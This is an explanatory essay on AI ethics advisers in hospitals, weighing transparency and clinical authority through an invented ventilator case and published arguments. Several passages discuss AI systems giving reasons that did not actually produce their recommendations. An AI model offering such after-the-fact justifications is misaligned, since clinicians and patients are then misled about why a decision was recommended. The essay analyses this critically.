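# AI ethical recommendations to nurses and physicians: transparency, clinical authority and accountability

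## How ethical decisions are made in hospitals and where AI advice enters

Hospitals have long used software to help staff reach a diagnosis or choose a treatment. An AI ethical recommendation is instead advice from an artificial intelligence system about what staff ought to do when values conflict, such as whether to withdraw life support, whether to override a patient's refusal of treatment, or which of two patients should get the last intensive care bed. A few research groups have built systems solely to give such advice, and anyone with a phone can ask a general chatbot the same questions. The practice raises problems of transparency (what staff and patients can know about the basis of the advice) and clinical authority (a clinician's recognised standing to judge a case and act on that judgment). It also makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a decision that goes wrong.

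Ethical and medical advice about the same choice can differ. *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece by physicians, describes a retired teacher who arrived frightened because an AI symptom checker had flagged a heart rhythm abnormality and favoured an invasive procedure. The software had made no medical mistake, but the teacher mostly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren, and medication with monitoring suited those aims better. Outcome data on which treatment tends to work do not measure how much a long recovery matters to this patient.

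A harder, invented case involves everyone whose role matters. A woman of 84 has spent sixteen days on a ventilator after severe pneumonia and cannot make decisions for herself. Eleven years ago she signed a document refusing "prolonged life support", without saying how long counts as prolonged. Her daughter asks the team to continue. The physician in charge thinks the document settles the matter and wants to withdraw the ventilator. The bedside nurse disagrees, because the patient told her, the evening before going on the ventilator, that she was willing to try it for a while. Someone on the team enters the case into an AI system, which recommends withdrawal.

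### Who decides what

Patients normally make their own treatment decisions. The American Nurses Association's *Code of Ethics for Nurses* (2025) recognizes a patient's moral and legal right to accept, refuse or end treatment without coercion or deception. To exercise this right, a patient needs decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand the relevant information, see how it applies to their own situation, weigh the options and communicate a choice. Capacity is specific to a particular decision at a particular time, so a patient may be able to name a spokesperson but not to judge a risky operation.

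When a patient has lost capacity, an advance directive can guide the decision. This is an oral or written statement, made while the person is still capable, about what treatment they would want later or who should decide for them. Because directives can become outdated, the American Medical Association (AMA) tells physicians in its *Code of Medical Ethics Chapter 5* to update the record when a patient's preferences change and to involve the surrogate in reviewing those preferences where possible, but nobody seems to have done this for the woman on the ventilator.

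A surrogate is the person, often a relative, who decides on the patient's behalf. According to the ANA, surrogates should follow the patient's earlier wishes and known values, so the daughter should not base her decision on her own wish to keep her mother alive. If there is no surrogate, the professionals should act in the patient's best interests, considering what they know of the patient's values. Surrogates find it hard to separate the patient's wishes from their own. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a *JAMA Network Open* study in which surrogates' own values, and their assumptions about life with dementia, seemed to contribute to what they recommended.

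The physician writes the order that puts a decision into effect. A ventilator, for example, stays on until the physician orders its withdrawal. The AMA's *Opinion 10.8* describes physicians as team leaders who combine the views of different professions into one plan of care.

The nurse carries out the order and is accountable for doing so. The ANA's *Provision 5* distinguishes acting with integrity from carrying out orders without moral discernment. Nurses also have a duty of advocacy. When a patient's rights or interests are in jeopardy, the ANA expects them to raise the concern with the person involved, then with a manager, and, if nothing changes, with outside bodies such as licensing boards. A nurse may also refuse to take part in something on grounds of conscience, provided she gives notice early enough for others to take over the patient's care. She may refuse an act but never a patient,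 as American Nurse's *From the Ethics Inbox* explains to a nurse troubled by having cared for a woman who had chosen to stop eating and drinking. In the ventilator case, reporting what the patient said that evening is advocacy. Declining to help remove the ventilator would be a conscientious objection, which would have to rest on the nurse's own moral convictions.

If the disagreement persists, the team or the daughter can ask for an ethics consultation, a hospital service in which trained people help staff, patients and families with an ethical question. According to the AMA's *Ethics Consultations* (2022), the service is meant to support "informed, deliberative decision making" by all of them. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), one of whom has practised this work, describe it in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*. The ethicist turns the staff's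 distress into a concrete question, sets out the moral benefits and drawbacks of each option, and compares the case with others that have clearer answers. Here an ethicist might ask what the patient meant by "prolonged", and what she had told her daughter since signing. The advice is not binding, and *AMA Code Says* (2016) describes the function of ethics committees as "advisory in nature". Under the AMA's guidance, however, a committee's recommendation about a patient goes into the medical record, where colleagues will read it.

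### Four principles without a ranking

Much of this advice uses the vocabulary of four principles: autonomy (respecting a person's own choices), beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly, including in the distribution of scarce resources). The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress built medical ethics around these principles, in an approach known as principlism that gives them no fixed order. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, observe that autonomy often takes precedence when the principles conflict. Byrnes and Robinson point out, however, that a diminished capacity to decide, or a high risk of serious and irreversible harm, can shift the balance away from autonomy.

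In the ventilator case, autonomy can support either choice, because the patient's directive favours withdrawal and her remark to the nurse favours waiting. Beneficence depends on the chance of a recovery that she would have thought worth having, and non-maleficence depends on how much another week of tubes and suctioning would harm her. Justice is relevant if another patient needs the bed.

The lack of a ranking is a problem for anyone building software to give such advice. A system that chooses between withdrawing and continuing treatment must weight these considerations somehow, using weights that a developer set or that the system learned from examples. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), an audit of value priorities in clinical choices, starts from the premise that medicine defines no single correct weighting. If that is right, there is no set of correct answers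 for grading the system's advice.

### Where the software comes in

Four kinds of system can bear on the decision about the ventilator, and they put different things on the screen.

An ethics adviser is a system built specifically to give ethical recommendations. Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, trace the idea to MedEthEx, a 2006 program that never got past testing. The best-known later prototype is METHAD, whose developers said they did not aim to produce a tool for clinical use. An adviser of this kind takes the facts of a case and returns a verdict on a proposed intervention. The system in the invented case is an ethics adviser of this kind.

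A preference predictor addresses the narrower question of what this patient would choose if she could. It estimates the answer from her characteristics and from data on what other people want. The output might be a high probability that she would refuse further ventilation, and the team would then have to decide what to do. The physicians in the Los Angeles Times hold that AI cannot determine what probabilities mean to a particular person. Proponents of preference predictors expect that statistics can at least predict a patient's choice more accurately than a relative can.

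General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in prose, but they were not designed as ethics consultants. In *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024), the bioethicist Craig Klugman described trying cases on Google's Gemini. The model declined to conduct an ethics consultation but offered "information and guidance on medical ethics". Its answers became less certain as the cases became more detailed, and it recommended a human consultation every time. Several generations of models have been released in the two years since. The article is also weaker evidence of use than its headline suggests, because the ethicists in it describe clinicians as tempted to use AI but do not say how many do.

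Prognostic tools estimate how likely a patient is to die within a given period. *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports that many hospitals are already introducing them. A mortality score contains no ethical advice, but it can influence an ethical decision. A very high score would strengthen the physician's case for withdrawal, although it has no bearing on whether the patient would have considered sixteen days prolonged.

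These systems may not remain separate. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Lennerz, 2026) proposes clinical agents that would combine ethical reasoning modules with profiles of patients' preferences and explicit conditions for human override. Ethicists may also use AI. Bioethics Today's *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents* lists support for complex consultations among the likely uses. Ward staff could then receive an AI's recommendation in a human consultant's words.

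### Why anyone wants the help

Ethics consultation services are scarce, and coverage varies by country. Even a small service requires recruiting and paying specialised staff. Byrnes and Robinson oppose AI consultants but grant that administrators of rural or underfunded hospitals would be tempted to license software instead.

Lack of time is another complaint, but the evidence for it is mixed. *How to introduce medical ethics at the bedside* (Meyer-Zehnder, Albisser Schleger and colleagues, 2017) studied a four-step Swiss model called METAP on three intensive care units and two geriatric wards. A worried staff member first consults a short checklist, then a colleague with some ethics training. The third step is a structured discussion among the ward team, and the fourth is an outside ethics consultation. In 122 questionnaires, staff generally reported enough time for the first three steps,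 but most of those who commented on the fourth wrote that there was never or seldom enough time for it. Those wards had little or no access to consultation during the study period, so the answers may reflect a shortage of consultants as well as of time. Even so, they complicate the argument that staff need AI advice because they are short of time. Staff already had time for quick help on the ward but lacked time for a long conversation with an outsider, which an instant recommendation does not provide.

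Distress is a third motive. Physicians and nurses report more stress when they feel unfit to handle a moral decision, and Benzinger and colleagues link that stress to burnout and, in extreme cases, resignation. Byrnes and Robinson think nurses are affected most because of their subsidiary role and long personal contact with patients. For example, a nurse may have to help switch off a patient's ventilator after spending twelve hours at the bedside.

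Ethical decisions in hospitals can also be inconsistent. Surrogates often misjudge what patients want, ethics services vary in quality, and bias may affect which patients surgeons select for major operations. Supporters of AI advice hope that software would treat similar cases the same way, although it might also repeat the same mistake across them.

Benzinger and colleagues compiled the most complete record of the early arguments for and against AI tools for ethical decisions in medicine. They searched four databases in September 2022 and analysed 44 papers, of which 20 were commentaries and only one was based on empirical research. Autonomy was the main concern on both sides. Supporters expected more accurate predictions of what incapacitated patients want and some relief for surrogates. Critics replied that predicting a person's wishes from social and demographic features reduces the person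 to a correlation, and that surrogates may suffer more when a prediction conflicts with their own judgment. Other critics expected staff to lose ethical skill through lack of practice, or hospitals to adjust the predictions to suit their budgets.

This literature has gaps that matter now. The papers discussed five tools, and developers had built only one of them, as a proof of concept. None was a general language model, and ChatGPT was released two months after the literature search. The papers barely discussed how people interact with the tools, and most did not mention whether anyone could explain the tools' output. It is also hard to settle whether the tools would help, because ethicists have not agreed on how to measure the quality of human consultation either.

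### What "transparency" and "authority" can mean

People who call for transparency in AI advice may be asking for any of three things. One is disclosure, which means telling those affected that staff used AI and which system they used. A physician who tells a patient's daughter, "we also ran this through a program, and it recommended withdrawal", has disclosed the use of AI, but the daughter may well ask why the program recommended that.

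An explanation would show her how the system arrived at its output. Perhaps it gave the directive great weight, and the entry form had no field for what the nurse had heard. Clinicians can usually explain the output of older decision tools by pointing to the medical history or a laboratory result. The physician Benjamin Collins told Kusterbeck that with an AI system, the clinician may have no idea what lay behind the recommendation. Such a system is a black box, meaning that its users cannot inspect, in a form they understand, how it gets from input to output.

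A justification gives reasons that would show the recommendation to be right, whether or not the system relied on them. Here, the reasons might be that the patient refused prolonged life support while she was capable, that sixteen days without improvement is prolonged, and that nothing she said later withdrew the refusal. The nurse can dispute the last step, and allowing such disputes is a large part of what makes a justification useful. The nurse could dispute it even if the system had relied on the patient's age alone, which only an explanation would reveal.

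"Authority" can mean either being believed or having the power to decide. Ethics consultants have considerable credibility but no power to decide. A physician does have that power, and can write an order even if the nurse finds the reasoning unpersuasive. If a hospital installs an AI ethics adviser but leaves every decision with its staff, clinicians can still override the system, meaning they can act against its recommendation.

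Klugman suggested to Kusterbeck that an algorithm is probably easier to ignore than a person who has written a note in the chart. But staff may also defer to the system, adopting a recommendation because of its source instead of weighing the reasons for it. A physician who already favours withdrawing treatment has little reason to question a program that recommends it. The nurse would then have to argue against both the physician and a program she cannot question, and her only evidence would be a remark the patient made one evening that nobody entered into the system.

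## The argument that hidden reasons make AI ethical advice unfit for use

Byrnes and Robinson think hospitals should not rely on a program whose reasons the nurse cannot question. Their paper appeared online in December 2024 and in print the following September. It is a philosophical argument that draws on one real case, and it reports no data. The part about transparency runs roughly as follows:

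1. Staff who make an ethically difficult decision must be able to explain and justify it to patients, families, colleagues and those who oversee their work.
2. To justify such a decision, they have to show why the considerations in its favour outweigh the considerations against it.
3. An ethics adviser gives staff a verdict and perhaps the weights or rules behind it, but never the reasons for those weights.
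4. Staff who rely on the adviser therefore cannot justify what they do, and so they fail a professional duty.

Two other papers support the first premise. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026), which concerns Britain's National Health Service, likewise holds that clinicians must justify and explain their decisions as well as make them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) adds a practical reason. Research consistently finds that poor transparency feeds disputes over withdrawing treatment, because families do not know what the doctors expect to happen, or whether the doctors' reason for stopping is futility or a shortage of resources. The daughter of the woman on the ventilator could easily end up in that position.

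The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Byrnes and Robinson defend with a case one of them encountered as a hospital ethicist.

### The boy who refused his HIV drugs

A 17-year-old who had been HIV positive since birth, and had taken antiretroviral drugs all his life, was admitted to hospital for something minor. Routine interventions became too much for him, and he began refusing the drugs. The nurses feared for his health, but they were also troubled by the idea of forcing medication on a young man who clearly understood his condition. The ethicist agreed that staff may sometimes override a distressed patient's refusal, especially when a single dose will save a life. But this patient would have to be forced to take the drugs twice a day, indefinitely, and in the long run they could help him only if he cooperated. The team could explain this reasoning to his family, and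 did so with more confidence than before.

If they had entered the case into an AI ethics adviser instead, and it had recommended honouring the refusal, they could have inferred that autonomy had outweighed the prevention of harm, but not why it did so here or why the answer might differ for a single life-saving dose. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to explaining a football result by saying that the winners scored more points.

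The comparison also applies to systems that are not black boxes in the usual sense. The METHAD prototype, for example, uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for a named factor, such as autonomy or the patient's age, and each connection has a known weight. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, calls it highly interpretable and describes a case in which users would see a value of almost 1 for following the patient's best interest, about 0.2 for autonomy and about 0.1 for beneficence. Hildt finds it unclear how these numbers relate to the way people weigh the same factors. A high score for "best interest" also doesn't show what the program counts as this patient's best interest.

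*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) distinguishes inference opacity from training opacity. A system has inference opacity when experts cannot say why an input leads to a particular output, and training opacity when they cannot say how the training data produced the system's internal settings. A fuzzy map has little inference opacity, but Byrnes and Robinson object that training opacity remains. The program finds its weights by searching for patterns in cases that ethicists have labelled permissible or problematic, and even its programmers cannot say why autonomy has the weight it does.

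The third premise is weaker against systems that work by explicit rules. A rule close to what the ethicist told the nurses might allow staff to override a refusal when one dose delivers the benefit, but forbid it when treatment depends on the patient's long-term cooperation. Byrnes and Robinson expect any real rule of this kind to be almost too complex to follow, and they point out that it would still come without a reason. But an ethicist also reaches a point where there are few further reasons to give. The ethicist could explain why a life of forced medication might be worse than the risks of stopping by describing what force would do to the boy's trust in his doctors, but might have little to add if asked why trust matters so much. The ethicist can still explain several steps further than the program, and can choose the explanation that answers the person asking.

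### Why a diagnosis needs less explaining

Hildt describes a system that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a likely cardiac arrest. The system never explains its alerts, but researchers could still test it on recorded calls because they could find out which patients had actually had a cardiac arrest. It detected a higher share of the arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster, but a larger share of its alarms were false.

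Nobody can do the same count for decisions to withdraw a ventilator. If the team withdraws it and the woman dies, her death does not show that the decision was wrong, and nobody will learn what would have happened if she had stayed on it for another fortnight. If the team continues and she survives, her survival does not show that she would have accepted the treatment. Hildt concludes that there is no objective accuracy in moral decisions. METHAD's developers compared its output with ethicists' judgments and textbook solutions, which measures agreement. Nobody could tell from the score whether a program had agreed with the ethicists for bad reasons or disagreed with them for good ones.

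People have to judge a recommendation mainly by the reasons for it, because there is so little else to check it against. The contrast with diagnosis is only partial, however. The recommendation to withdraw depends partly on a forecast of the woman's recovery, and researchers can test forecasts. Diagnostic tools also involve value judgments. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) note in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that a diagnostic program may contain assumptions about what a normal or healthy body is.

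### Can accuracy stand in for reasons?

Doctors used aspirin for many years before anyone understood how it worked. Some philosophers think medicine should likewise accept an opaque AI tool if it has proved reliable.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this that they call computational reliabilism. On this view, staff can justifiably believe a program's output if the program produces trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may trust the dose without being able to follow the calculation, provided there is evidence that the system is reliable. This evidence comes from comparison with known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether the results are an artefact of the model, a record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgment.

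They also doubt that explanation tools solve the problem. Developers often attach a second program to an opaque one to show which features mattered. But the second program is also opaque, so the user gets an appealing picture with no assurance that it represents what the first program did. Hildt reports a supporting study in which researchers trained three networks to grade dementia from brain scans. Each network classified more than 82 percent of the test scans correctly, but the same explanation method highlighted some different brain regions for each. The study concerned diagnosis, but an AI ethics adviser that used the same kind of explanation could have the same problem.

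Durán and Jongsma do not extend their defence to ethical advice. They hold that reliability justifies believing a result, but that acting on it needs further justification. For example, if an algorithm correctly finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, two physicians may accept the result and both aim for safety, yet treat the baby differently. One starts antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Durán and Jongsma say that staff and patients have to deliberate about such trade-offs, and that nobody has found a convincing way for an algorithm to settle them by itself.

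Their own test would in any case be hard for an ethics adviser to pass. No experimental data show whether withdrawing a ventilator was right, and the known solutions are the opinions of other ethicists.

Véliz and colleagues accept that an opaque tool can be reliable, but worry that it may contain hidden value judgments. If a black box recommends chemotherapy, the patient and clinician cannot tell whether the recommendation depends on an assumption about how much pain is tolerable or how much a longer life is worth, so they cannot object to that assumption. A reliable tool can also become unreliable when circumstances change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that correctly treats a patient's postcode as a warning sign because a toxic factory stands nearby. After the factory closes, the program still treats the postcode as a warning sign, and patients have surgery they do not need. An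 ethics adviser trained on old cases could become outdated in a way that is harder to notice, and Hildt warns that it may perpetuate past positions in medical ethics.

Accuracy does matter in the decision about the ventilator. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers the reply that greater accuracy could make up for less transparency. If an opaque tool predicted survival better than the intensive care team could, the daughter might reasonably want to know its estimate. She would learn how likely her mother is to recover, but not whether that chance justifies two more weeks on the machine.

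### Wynn's case for opaque tools in nursing

In March 2025 Wynn's *The ethics of non-explainable artificial intelligence* applied the argument from accuracy to bedside nursing. The article, written for clinical nurses, describes an invented nurse, Sarah, in a long-term care facility. An opaque tool flags a resident, Ms Greene, as at high risk of pressure ulcers, although she seems stable. Sarah cannot explain the warning, but she knows the tool has a good record. She repositions Ms Greene more often and adds skin checks, and days later she finds early signs of skin breakdown in time to stop them getting worse.

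Wynn supports the example with several arguments, many drawn from a literature review in which most of the published reasoning favoured non-explainable AI. Wynn argues that nurses in fast-moving situations already act on intuition and rules of thumb, that explanations supplied afterwards by a second program can create false confidence, and that testing can expose a biased tool even if nobody can explain it. On patient autonomy, Wynn cites Christen and colleagues, who found that autonomy carried less intuitive moral weight than principles such as non-maleficence and worked more as a "bridge value" that helps people reach practical decisions. Wynn concludes that a nurse can respect autonomy by discussing a recommendation in light of the patient's values, without explaining the algorithm.

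Sarah's decision is easy to accept because little could go wrong. Extra repositioning would at most make Ms Greene somewhat less comfortable, and Sarah can soon check her skin for some evidence of whether the warning was right. Withdrawing a ventilator is irreversible, and no later finding confirms that it was right. Wynn does not deny this difference. The article's examples are mostly about predicting risk, and Wynn names end-of-life care as an area where explainable AI could help nurses and accepts that intensive care may require more explanation than other settings.

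The argument about autonomy is the hardest to apply to ethical advice, because staff would often be asking an ethics adviser how much weight autonomy deserves. Research on how much weight people intuitively give autonomy cannot settle how much it should have for a particular woman with an ambiguous directive.

### Is human judgment any more transparent?

Wynn's remark about intuition is part of a wider objection that critics hold machines to a standard no clinician meets. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject both the idea that medical AI must be more transparent than people and the assumption that anyone can effectively inspect a human decision. A nurse may sense that a patient has had enough before she can say what she noticed, and an ethicist may give careful reasons for a judgment that began as a gut reaction.

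Physicians also rely on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) without being able to explain how the scanner works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews this argument and sides with those who doubt that explainability is necessary, since an AI tool forms only one part of a clinician's assessment. It also describes the opposing worry, that a clinician who wants to reject a black box's recommendation has no reasoning to refute. That worry fits the nurse's situation better than the scanner comparison, because an MRI scan gives the physician an image to interpret, whereas the ethics adviser gave the team an instruction to withdraw the ventilator.

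Byrnes and Robinson can answer the objection without claiming that ethicists' minds are easy to inspect. An ethicist offers reasons to persuade, and a clinician who disagrees is under pressure to respond to them. The ethicist can then correct a misunderstanding or add something new. The clinician can also supply details that an entry form has no room for. The nurse would tell a human ethicist what the patient said on the evening before going on the ventilator, and the ethicist would have to change the advice or say why the remark did not matter. Byrnes and Robinson make this point mainly to defend a separate argument about authority, but it is also their best reply to the objection.

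It does change what they are asking for. Human advisers can meet this standard by giving reasons and responding sensibly to objections, even if nobody understands their inner workings. A machine could in principle do the same.

*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* identifies another difference between people and software. Uncertainty is an ordinary part of medicine, but a program's opacity is a feature of its design, and a hospital can foresee that this opacity will obstruct a proper explanation if a patient is harmed. The paper does not argue that every system must be fully transparent. Still, a hospital can choose a more transparent program, an option it does not have when hiring an ethicist.

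### Reasons on request

Language models can produce reasons for almost anything, so a developer could let an ethics adviser make the recommendation and have ChatGPT explain it. Byrnes and Robinson reject this arrangement, comparing it to an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to fit in a round of golf. Since he cannot tell the patient that, he searches Google for reasons why physicians choose caesareans and gives her one. It is a genuine reason for caesareans, but not his reason for recommending this one. Similarly, ChatGPT might describe why some people would recommend withdrawal, but it would not explain why the ethics adviser did.

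In the story, the reason the obstetrician gives does not explain his decision, but the reason may still be good. If the baby is in danger, that is a good reason for a caesarean whatever he had planned for the afternoon, and a second physician could confirm the danger. The patient should still worry, because the obstetrician would have said the same thing if the baby had been fine. A justification that staff have checked may therefore be enough for a single decision. A hospital that relies on an AI adviser repeatedly also needs an explanation, because it has to know whether the system would detect when a reason does not apply.

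Byrnes and Robinson mainly had in mind two programs, one to make recommendations and one to explain them. A nurse today can ask a single language model for both the recommendation and the reasons, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The golf story fits these models less well, because the written reasoning may have helped produce the recommendation. Audits of the models have to test whether it did.

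### What the nurse can tell the daughter

The daughter asks the nurse why the program recommended withdrawal. The nurse can truthfully name the program, say what it recommended, and list the facts the team entered, adding that her own conversation with the patient was not among them. She can also say that nobody on the ward knows how the program weighed those facts, and that she and the physician disagree.

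The clinician cannot truthfully tell the patient's daughter that the program "respected your mother's wishes". The team entered the mother's directive, but the clinician does not know how much it affected the recommendation. Even if the screen showed a score for autonomy and the clinician read it out, the daughter would not know why autonomy received that score.

The daughter may also suspect that the hospital wants the bed. Knowing how the developers designed the program would help here, even if nobody could see how it reached this verdict. Hildt reports that METHAD's developers left justice out of their model, so it considers only the individual patient. If the program in this case had the same design, the nurse could tell the daughter that it had not weighed the needs of other patients. She could not give that assurance about a commercial product whose maker kept the design secret.

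The physician will have to defend the decision, whatever the program recommended. A defense based on the directive and the prognosis gives the daughter a real justification that does not depend on the program. If the physician has no such defense, the program's agreement does not supply one. Byrnes and Robinson's argument is convincing against a team that offers the recommendation as its reason for acting. It is weaker against a team that uses a program to find considerations it may have overlooked and then weighs them itself, although Byrnes and Robinson doubt that advice staff are free to ignore would be worth having. They claim strong but not conclusive reasons against AI ethics consultants, and put the burden on hospital leaders to solve the problems before using such programs.

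### What adequate transparency would contain

An adviser that met these objections would show staff the facts it had received, so that the nurse could see what was missing. It would also state which values it weighs, which it leaves out, and any threshold that turns a score into a recommendation. METHAD's scores run from 0 to 1, and its developers counted scores of 0.5 or higher as support for treatment, a cut-off that Hildt calls arbitrary.

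The reasons would have to concern this patient and include what would reverse the recommendation, as the ethicist did by contrasting a single dose with two a day for life. Durán and Jongsma want treatment tools to rank several suitable options and give information about risks. An ethics adviser could do the same, which would allow a compromise such as one more week on the ventilator with a set review date. Finally, staff would need a way to object and get an answer that addresses the objection.

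*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by proposing that every agent consult an "Ethical Reasoning Module". The module would review the agent's decisions and discuss them with the agent to reduce ethical conflict. It could be part of the agent, a separate program or another company's service, and regulators would have to approve it. It would keep a structured record of the inputs, outputs, reasoning and its exchanges with the agent, including the trade-offs they considered. Practitioners, patients and their proxies could question or reject a decision, and the system would record who had done so. High-risk or irreversible steps would trigger human review. Bisson and colleagues expect the records to be so long that ethics committees will need special tools and training to read them.

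They offer this as a short framework and report no test of it. In their example, a 67-year-old with advanced pancreatic cancer wants aggressive treatment whatever the odds, and the agent recommends palliative care because further chemotherapy would be toxic and gain him little time. A good record would show that the agent had put avoiding harm above the patient's wishes. The agent's reasons for doing so might be persuasive, but two programs that agree could be making the same mistake, and the written reasoning may not be what produced the decision.

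The list of inputs is the least ambitious part of the proposal and probably the most useful to the nurse. The nurse could see from it that nobody had entered the patient's remark about trying the ventilator for a while. But a reviewer who had never spoken to the nurse would have no reason to look for that remark.

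## The argument that AI ethical advice takes authority from clinicians

The nurse in the ventilator case has information that the program lacks. Whether that information helps the patient depends partly on what the hospital has told staff to do when they disagree with the program. In their second argument, Byrnes and Robinson contend that this instruction puts hospitals in a dilemma. Staff gain little from consulting the program if they are free to ignore it, but if they have to follow it, nobody can stop it when it is wrong.

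Byrnes and Robinson apply both arrangements to the case of the 17-year-old who refused his HIV drugs. In the first, the hospital gives staff the final say, and the program recommends honouring the refusal. The team asked because it was torn, and a recommendation without reasons doesn't help it understand the case. Staff who already leaned towards honouring the refusal will follow the recommendation, and staff who leaned the other way probably won't. They still have to decide whether honouring the refusal is right, just as they did before consulting the program. Byrnes and Robinson expect staff to conclude before long that entering the data was a waste of time.

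Now suppose the hospital presents the program as more expert than its staff and treats its recommendations as directives. This time the program recommends forcing the drugs on the boy twice a day, perhaps because of a gap in the training cases, a design fault or a typing error by the team. Staff may suspect an error, but they have to carry out the recommendation. The hospital is also unlikely to discover the error, because following the program has become standard practice, so the same fault can affect later patients.

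A hospital could solve this by employing ethicists to check the program, but Byrnes and Robinson point out that an ethicist would have to review the case to check a recommendation. The hospital would then be paying for the work the software was supposed to save.

The objection to optional advice is the weaker half of the dilemma. Byrnes and Robinson describe clinicians who are conflicted and unsure, but predict that they will follow only advice that matches their inclinations. A clinician who is torn has no settled inclination, so a recommendation could sway her. Following it would be reasonable only if she had grounds to think the program was right more often than she was. Such grounds are hard to find in ethics because nobody can count the correct answers.

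### What it means to obey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that helps show what a binding recommendation would take from the nurse. His central example is an arbitrator. Two people who cannot settle a dispute agree to accept the arbitrator's decision, which is supposed to be based on the reasons that already apply to them. The decision then replaces those reasons. A party who merely weighs it against her own view of the merits has not really accepted the arbitration.

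Raz held that an authority is normally legitimate if people who follow it act on their own reasons better than they would by deciding for themselves. A binding ethics adviser would have to pass this test. It would also need to have the relevant reasons, since an arbitrator cannot decide for the parties without hearing them. The program in the ventilator case never received the patient's remark, so a nurse who obeyed it would set aside a reason that nobody had weighed.

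Raz also described a limit on authority that Byrnes and Robinson do not consider. He distinguished clear mistakes from great ones, using the example of a long sum. If only one of thirty numbers has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total is obviously wrong, though perhaps by very little. A total that is out by several thousand may look plausible until someone adds up the numbers again. People can therefore follow an authority except when it is clearly mistaken, without having to redo its work.

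A hospital could adopt this as a rule, telling staff to follow the program unless it has made a clear mistake. Staff could then reject a recommendation based on a mistyped age, or on a list of facts that left out the patient's remark. But they would probably not notice if the program gave slightly too little weight to every refusal of treatment. To detect that, they would have to weigh the considerations themselves in many cases, which the rule forbids.

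### Deferring about right and wrong

Few people object when a nurse relies on the laboratory's report of a patient's potassium level. But many people would be disturbed if she helped to withdraw a ventilator and her only justification was that an expert, even a reliable one, had told her it was right.

One explanation draws on the philosopher Alison Hills, who has argued that accepting a moral claim on trust may let a person know that it is true, but does not by itself let them understand why. They may be unable to explain the claim or to see what would follow if the facts were different. Staff who learned only that the boy's refusal should stand would be in this position.

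Another explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify, whereas a hospital can check its laboratory against samples with known values. Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability*, an essay on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, observes that people rarely meet anyone they regard as an expert on morality in general, and would seldom follow such a person without further thought. Sparrow does think that following someone's moral advice can be appropriate once we have established their authority on a particular matter. A nurse who has looked after hundreds of dying patients might have that kind of authority about what a prolonged death is like.

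David Enoch, who defends moral deference, offers a serious objection to this argument. He argues that when other people will suffer from a mistake, refusing to consult a more reliable judge exposes them to extra risk for the sake of one's own independence. His point is especially strong in a hospital, where the patient suffers most of the harm from a wrong decision. If there were good evidence that a program judged these cases better than the staff did, their wish to think for themselves would be a poor reason to ignore its advice.

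Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, doubt that such evidence is close. They set two goals for decisions in clinical ethics, accuracy and transparency. A decision is accurate when it best fits the relevant values and the weight each deserves in the case, and transparent when patients receive an explanation in terms of those values and weights. For its use to be justified, AI should help clinicians and ethics committees do better on both goals than they do now.

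Demaree-Cotton and colleagues compare the accuracy of AI in ethics with its accuracy in reading lung scans. A program can become better than radiologists at spotting cancer because its training includes early scans on which radiologists missed a tumour that later evidence confirmed. A program that learns only from the verdicts of ethics committees has no such evidence to correct those verdicts, so at best it will match the committees. The proposed training cases are also rather easy, such as whether to perform painful emergency surgery on an unconscious adult who will probably recover. It is unclear whether the trade-offs in such a case carry over to the case of Charlie Gard, a child who, as they describe it, faced three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life.

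They are more hopeful about combining the verdicts of many committees, or training a program on a very large number of ordinary people's judgments about simple cases. They also note that a program that only matched a committee would be an improvement when there is no time to convene one. This supports some deference in an emergency at night if the case resembles those the program learned from, but the ventilator team has days to decide and its problem is unusual.

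### Human consultants cannot give orders either

Hospitals pay for ethicists' advice even though ethicists have no power to enforce it. The objection is that if advice were pointless whenever clinicians were free to reject it, ethicists' advice would be pointless too.

Byrnes and Robinson reply that an ethicist, unlike a program, can argue back and ask for missing details. They add that a clinician has grounds to discount a program's verdict, because it depends on the description she entered. They see a consultation with an ethicist as a process in which both sides learn from each other and can reach a shared decision, whereas a program's verdict comes from outside the team.

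This reply defends ethicists well, but it narrows the dilemma to verdicts given without a conversation, and many AI systems can hold a conversation. A language model could ask a nurse whether the patient said anything about ventilation after signing her directive, and revise its advice based on the answer. It would still lack some of an ethicist's influence, because a physician who dislikes its questions can end the chat.

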